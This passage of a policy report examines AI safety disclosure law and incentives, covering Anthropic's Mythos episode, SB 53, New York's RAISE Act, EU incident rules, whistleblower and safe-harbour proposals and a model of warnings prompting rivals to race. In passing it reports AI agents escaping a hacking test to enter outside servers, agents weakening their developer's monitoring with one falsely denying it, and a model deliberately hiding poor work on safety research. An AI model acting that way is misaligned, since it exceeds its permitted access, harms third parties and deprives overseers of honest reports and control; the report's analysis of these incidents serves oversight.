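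The effect of these disclosures is hard to separate from that of the model's actual abilities. Anthropic had shared Mythos with security agencies, which could assess its abilities themselves. Political hostility may also have mattered, since the administration had been fighting the company for months. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release, while a source close to the company told Axios only that officials had known of the plan and not objected. If Anthropic had hidden Mythos's abilities, the agencies would have had more reason to distrust the company once someone else discovered them.

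The order still gives other developers a reason to describe their models' dangers less vividly. Anthropic's warnings helped establish it as the company with the most dangerous product, and the order then took only Anthropic's product off the market, based on a finding that other models could reproduce.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the law behind it was not designed for models that people use over the internet. Anthropic negotiated instead of waiting for a court to decide. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. After restoring the models, Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would become its first chief global affairs officer.

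Anthropic has promised to report jailbreaks directly to an authority that has already shut down a product over one. To make the response more predictable, Anthropic proposed that developers and governments score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. A common scale would help a company that honestly reports a minor problem, if officials accept the score.

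### Amodei's proposals and Coxon's resignation

Williams and Freund had argued that if competition prevents one company from slowing down, Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that bind everyone. Amodei moved in that direction in the autumn. In September he called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

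The prospectus that Anthropic filed between the two appeals shows that it would do little of this alone. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company would accept evaluators inside its offices even if its rivals didn't, but it would adopt the other measures only if they applied across the industry. Its business plan also depends on using AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei's proposed wait would slow that work. A director of Anthropic could reasonably support a law requiring every company to wait but vote against Anthropic waiting alone.

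David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks had made the same accusation a year earlier. Large companies can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than small ones. But the proposed wait would apply to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and the accusation does not explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms or held back Mythos.

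In its February scaling policy, Anthropic made one promise to slow down even if its competitors did not. If it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of everyone else in building a model that could greatly speed up AI research, it would delay until it had a strong argument that the danger was under control. Because OpenAI and Google are so close behind, this condition may never be met.

Critics can argue that Anthropic keeps its commitments only until they threaten its competitive position. It gave up a Pentagon contract and two months of wider Mythos sales while continuing to build stronger models, but it dropped the promise that could have made it stop building them. Anthropic answers that its competitive position allows it to do safety research and influence the law. That may be true, but the same argument would justify dropping almost any commitment that hurt that position enough,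 and outsiders cannot easily tell when the company is making the argument sincerely.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Coxon's criticism was of the enterprise as a whole and does not show that Anthropic had hidden a particular finding. Anthropic's policy promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns, so Coxon should not have had to choose between speaking out and keeping equity, as departing OpenAI employees had to before May 2024.

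Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, stayed at the company. He personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

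## Laws and proposals that protect or compel disclosure

A government that wants companies to disclose safety findings can protect those who report or penalise those who stay silent. Aviation and medicine have long relied on protecting those who report, whereas the first AI laws mainly compel disclosure. These laws cover few of the incidents that OpenAI's agents caused in 2026.

### Protected reporting in aviation

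On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

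The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports instead through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics use it to report mistakes and hazards. NASA removes the names, adds the reports to a public database and alerts the FAA to urgent dangers.

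If a pilot climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA may not use the report against the pilot. If the FAA learns of the climb from radar, it can still record a violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the climb was inadvertent, did not show incompetence, and was the pilot's first violation in five years. The protection excludes accidents and crimes, and an injured passenger can still sue.

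Legal protection seems to produce more reports. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and free of punishment. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 a year to 40 or 50. The extra reports most likely described events that controllers would previously have kept to themselves, since the number of such events had probably not tripled.

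It is harder to show that the reports prevent crashes. US airlines have far fewer fatal accidents than in 1976, but they also have better navigation and cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are getting too close to the ground. NASA cautions against using its database to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

Trout and colleagues propose a similar anonymous database for AI incidents, run by the US standards agency NIST, along with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Anonymity would be hard to preserve because there are so few leading developers. Anyone who followed the news could identify OpenAI from a report about agents that escaped a hacking test and ran code on 41 of another company's servers. The FAA's promise also covers the punishment pilots fear most, whereas an AI company faces lawsuits as well as regulators.

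### The Patient Safety Act of 2005

Hospitals had that worry too, and Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. It lets hospitals and doctors send error reports to patient safety organisations, outside bodies listed by the federal government. These organisations compare reports from many hospitals and advise on how to prevent errors.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose because two infusion pumps look alike. The nurse's report to the patient safety organisation and the analysis of it are privileged, so the patient's lawyer cannot get them in discovery. The patient can still sue, read the medical record and question the nurse under oath. The Act does not protect original records or information the hospital collected for another purpose. A judge can release a report that contains evidence of a crime.

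A privilege for safety reports is difficult to maintain when a state requires reports of its own. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that reports required by state law do not become privileged when a hospital also places them in its patient safety system. An AI developer with a similar privilege would face the same dispute over any incident report that California required.

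A 2019 survey by a federal inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80% said the organisation's feedback had helped prevent harm, though this figure reflects the hospitals' opinions rather than counts of injured patients.

The evidence from anaesthesia is more encouraging, but it supports a different method. In the Closed Claims Project, which began in 1985, anaesthetists studied insurers' files on finished malpractice claims and found that many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed they were short of oxygen. Better monitoring became standard. Trout and colleagues credit the pooled data with helping to cut deaths sharply and make insurance easier to get. The files existed because patients had made claims, so legal exposure can produce safety data as well as discourage it.

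### Evidence of later repairs

The US evidence rule on later repairs, which may help OpenAI in the ChatGPT lawsuits, can also protect a company whose agent breaks into a computer. If an AI agent under test enters a stranger's server on Monday and the developer cuts off its tests from the internet on Tuesday, the server's owner cannot use that change in federal court to prove that the test was careless. The owner can use it to show that the precaution was possible, but only if the developer denies that.

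The rule covers only changes made after the injury in the case. If the agent had entered another company's server on Wednesday through a connection the developer missed, that company could tell jurors about Tuesday's change. The agent's logs also remain open to discovery. The rule probably has little effect on behaviour, because a company that knowingly leaves a danger in place risks harming more people and paying punitive damages, which is already a strong reason to fix it.

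### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the state. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
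- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

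Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Hazardous behaviour often appears in these models before public release.

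The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist cannot get them from the state through a records request. However, the Act does not make them privileged, so a plaintiff can still request the developer's copy in discovery. The office can also pass reports to other agencies. Filing a report therefore exposes a developer to much the same legal risk as writing an internal memo.

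The California Legislature's *CA SB53* caps penalties at $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to report, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own published safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes, so the threat of a public lawsuit for hiding an incident is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

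### New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's definitions but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it cannot wait to finish an investigation.

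The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds deadlines measured in days.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
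| What developers must report | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
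| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

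New York's law does not let victims sue over a missed report, but it expressly preserves their rights under other laws. Large developers must register and pay for the office that supervises them, which can also issue rules requiring more information after an incident. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration has opened and the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

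As more states collect reports, one state may learn of a danger that another has missed. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials notice patterns across companies without making the reports public.

### Which of the 2026 incidents the rules would cover

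No regulator or court is known to have ruled on how these definitions apply to OpenAI's agents. On a plain reading, the state laws don't cover most of what happened. If New York's law had been in force at the time, its column would be the same as California's.

| Incident | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably not covered, because there was no reported injury or sign of $1 billion in damage | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach, if the rules apply to the models being tested |
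| Entry to the Australian Medicare portal | Probably not covered, for the same reasons | Possibly a cybersecurity breach |
| Messages on the German wiki | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| Agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring | Possibly covered, especially the agent that falsely denied it | Probably not covered without serious harm or a security breach |
| GPT-6 Astra's hidden poor work on safety research | Probably not covered, because doing worse work does not clearly subvert a control | Probably not covered |

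The deception trigger matters most for incidents in which nobody is hurt. The developer must judge whether the model's behaviour shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company worried about legal exposure has a reason to decide that it does not, in which case the state may never learn of the incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill. The test was not designed to provoke deception, so the exclusion for tests might not apply, but California would still need evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI and not merely found a gap in its defences.

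The EU rules suit break-ins better because they do not require mass casualties or enormous losses, though Constantin notes that they fit the German wiki poorly. They may also cover a death linked to a chatbot, since an incident can count if a system led to the death indirectly. The state laws would usually not cover a single suicide, because a chatbot that gives harmful encouragement has not obviously escaped its developer's control.

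Even a report filed on time might not reach the victim. If California's law had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, 15 days after its security team recorded it and two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California's government, which may share reports with the US federal government and state agencies. Neither state's law requires a developer to warn the organisation whose computers its agent entered.

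### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 lets employees report some risks that their employer has chosen not to report. For example, if a monitoring engineer believes an agent's deception counts as a critical safety incident but executives decide not to report it, the engineer may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the employee every month and share the disclosures every quarter with its directors and officers, except any the employee has accused.

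If dismissed, the engineer has to show that the disclosure contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway.

These special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sells the model and notices the same danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not every report of a danger that breaks no law. Neither law clearly covers disclosures to journalists or private testing groups, a gap Charlie Bullock noted after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still calls the Act a step forward, partly because it requires companies to tell employees about their rights.

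New York dropped whistleblower protections and third-party audits from the final version of its AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. EU law is broader, because its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act on their report or the danger is imminent.

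### Safe harbours for developers that disclose

None of these AI laws gives a developer much in return for reporting. A safe harbour would, by protecting the developer from some liability if it met conditions such as disclosing a danger promptly. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed a safe harbour for developers of AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Developers would have been immune from many claims over a tool's errors if they published its test results, limits and instructions, and updated them within 30 days of discovering a new kind of failure.

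If such a tool overlooks a drug interaction and a patient dies, the family could sue the doctor who relied on it, but often not the developer, even if the developer could have fixed the error cheaply. The main objection to safe harbours is that immunity removes the incentive that liability gives companies to make their products safer. A company could publish a list of known dangers without fixing any of them.

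Supporters can reply that the law could protect the report without excusing the harm. The Patient Safety Act makes the hospital's analysis privileged but leaves the patient's claim intact. But hiding the report also makes the harm harder to prove. In the earlier example of a defect that does $100 million of harm, the company pays $30 million for the repair because a test result in its files would help victims win. If a privilege conceals the result and their chance of winning falls to 24%, leaving the defect alone costs the company an expected $24 million, which is less than the repair.

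A better safe harbour would require companies to fix a problem as well as report it. The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered something like this since 1995. A company that discovers its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days, can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. It does not waive this part of the fine if the violation caused serious harm, and neighbours can still sue.

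That policy has had modest results. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that companies mostly used it to report minor violations, such as faulty paperwork. A similar policy for AI might lead companies to report many harmless mistakes but keep quiet about dangerous ones.

A legislature could remove punitive damages for an AI developer that reports a danger, warns the people at risk and fixes the problem on time, but still require it to compensate anyone harmed. Victims would keep their evidence and their claims. This would reduce the penalty for learning about a danger, but not the cost of fixing it. A company would still have a reason not to test if it expected to escape most claims that way, so the law would also have to require tests.

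### Protection for outside testers

If outsiders can test a company's product, they can find problems the company chose not to look for. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how computer security researchers usually disclose a weakness. They tell the developer privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish. The weakness exists whether or not a researcher writes about it, and publication helps other developers avoid it. Many companies pay researchers for such reports.

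People who test AI models have less certain legal protection. If a researcher finds wording that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's data, the company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue, because its terms of use may forbid attempts to get around safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to take either step against people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Such a promise wouldn't bind a prosecutor or a third party whose data the researcher sees. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research as hacking, but it is unclear how much AI testing the policy covers.

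*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends targeted safe harbours for good-faith research and for auditors who inspect a company's private records. An auditor would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protection should not create a "liability gap" in which nobody is held responsible for harm. Under the proposal, directors and some regulators would see full audit reports, while the public might get a summary. A plaintiff could still learn from the summary that a fuller report existed and request it in discovery.

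### Tests that are themselves illegal

A promise not to sue does not help when the test is a crime. In the US, it is generally a crime for a developer to test whether its image generator can produce sexual images of children. The developer can test separately whether the generator makes sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, and infer that it might combine them. That inference could be wrong in either direction, and the developer cannot directly check whether a new safeguard works.

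In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. The authorisation could carry conditions, such as requiring testers to keep any illegal images secure. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, had recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

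This narrow protection covers an authorised tester who makes an image to prevent abuse, but not a company whose product makes one for a customer. It also leaves testing optional. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, wanted the government to make testing compulsory, because a company that prefers not to know can decline to apply.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

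The court requirement would have made it harder to issue an order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market. That could encourage honest reporting, since a developer that disclosed a modest weakness would have less reason to fear an overnight shutdown. But a regulator often has only preliminary evidence of a new danger, and most of it comes from the developer. Without strong testing and reporting duties, the government might be unable to prove that a catastrophe was imminent until it was too late to prevent it. A company could also more easily choose a lenient evaluator if evaluators were unlicensed.

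Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

A federal law could spare companies duplicate reports without overriding the state rules. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. New York can do the same, but it would still receive copies of the reports. If Congress replaced the state rules with weaker federal ones, developers would have less paperwork, but officials would learn about fewer incidents.

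### Warnings that prompt rivals to speed up

Most of these proposals assume that more warnings make people safer. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a model in which a warning can also make an accident more likely. When a lab announces that its AI model is dangerous, defenders can repair their systems, but a rival may conclude that the lab has pulled ahead and rush to catch up.

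In Ding's numerical example, a rival that speeds up gains 10 units if the lab is ahead and nothing if it isn't. It also loses 6 units either way, 3 of them because the confirmed danger makes rushing riskier. It therefore speeds up only if it thinks the lab has at least a 60% chance of being ahead. Since 70% of labs with a dangerous finding are ahead, the rival would always speed up if the law made all of them publish.

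When warnings are voluntary, labs that are ahead stay silent more often because they have more to lose if a rival tries to catch up. A warning is then weaker evidence that a lab is ahead, and the rival does not always respond.

Suppose the government pays labs to issue warnings. More labs then issue them, including more of those that are ahead. If the rival's behaviour stayed the same, a warning would become better evidence of a lead. The rival therefore speeds up more often, and some leading labs stop issuing warnings in response, until 60% of warnings again come from labs that are ahead. An official who checked only how reliably warnings indicate a lead would see no change, even though the race had become faster.

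Each public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and each decision by the rival to speed up raises it by 4. Warnings therefore help only if the rival speeds up after fewer than 75% of them. The table shows the effect of different subsidies, in the same units as the rival's gains. The last column covers all of the lab's projects, most of which produce no warning, so its figures are small.

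| Subsidy for a warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

In this model, a small subsidy for warnings helps because a lab ignores the benefit of its warnings to others and so warns too rarely. Without a subsidy, the lab warns only when doing so reduces its own expected losses from an accident, after allowing for its rival's response. Both labs face the same accident, so these warnings make everyone safer. A large subsidy backfires because it can persuade the lab to issue warnings that don't reduce these losses. Ding counts legal safe harbours among the outside rewards that can have this effect.

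A confidential channel works much better in the example, although it reaches fewer defenders and each report lowers the risk by only 2 points. Labs that are ahead can use it to warn defenders without alerting the rival. This supports exempting reports from public-records requests, as California and New York do. But those reports go to state officials and would reduce the danger only if the officials told the people who could repair the affected systems.

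The model has one lab, one rival and invented figures, so a legislature cannot use it to work out when a subsidy would be too large. It also assumes that a warning reveals only the danger. Anthropic also published test scores when it announced Mythos, so rivals did not have to guess at its progress. Ding concedes that the public record cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. There is better evidence that labs react to news of progress in general, since OpenAI has said it began work on a famous mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

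The argument for confidentiality is strongest when a finding reveals a powerful new ability, such as breaking into software. Rivals would learn little about who was ahead from a finding that a chatbot worsens its users' delusions, so fear of a race is a poor reason to keep that finding from the public.
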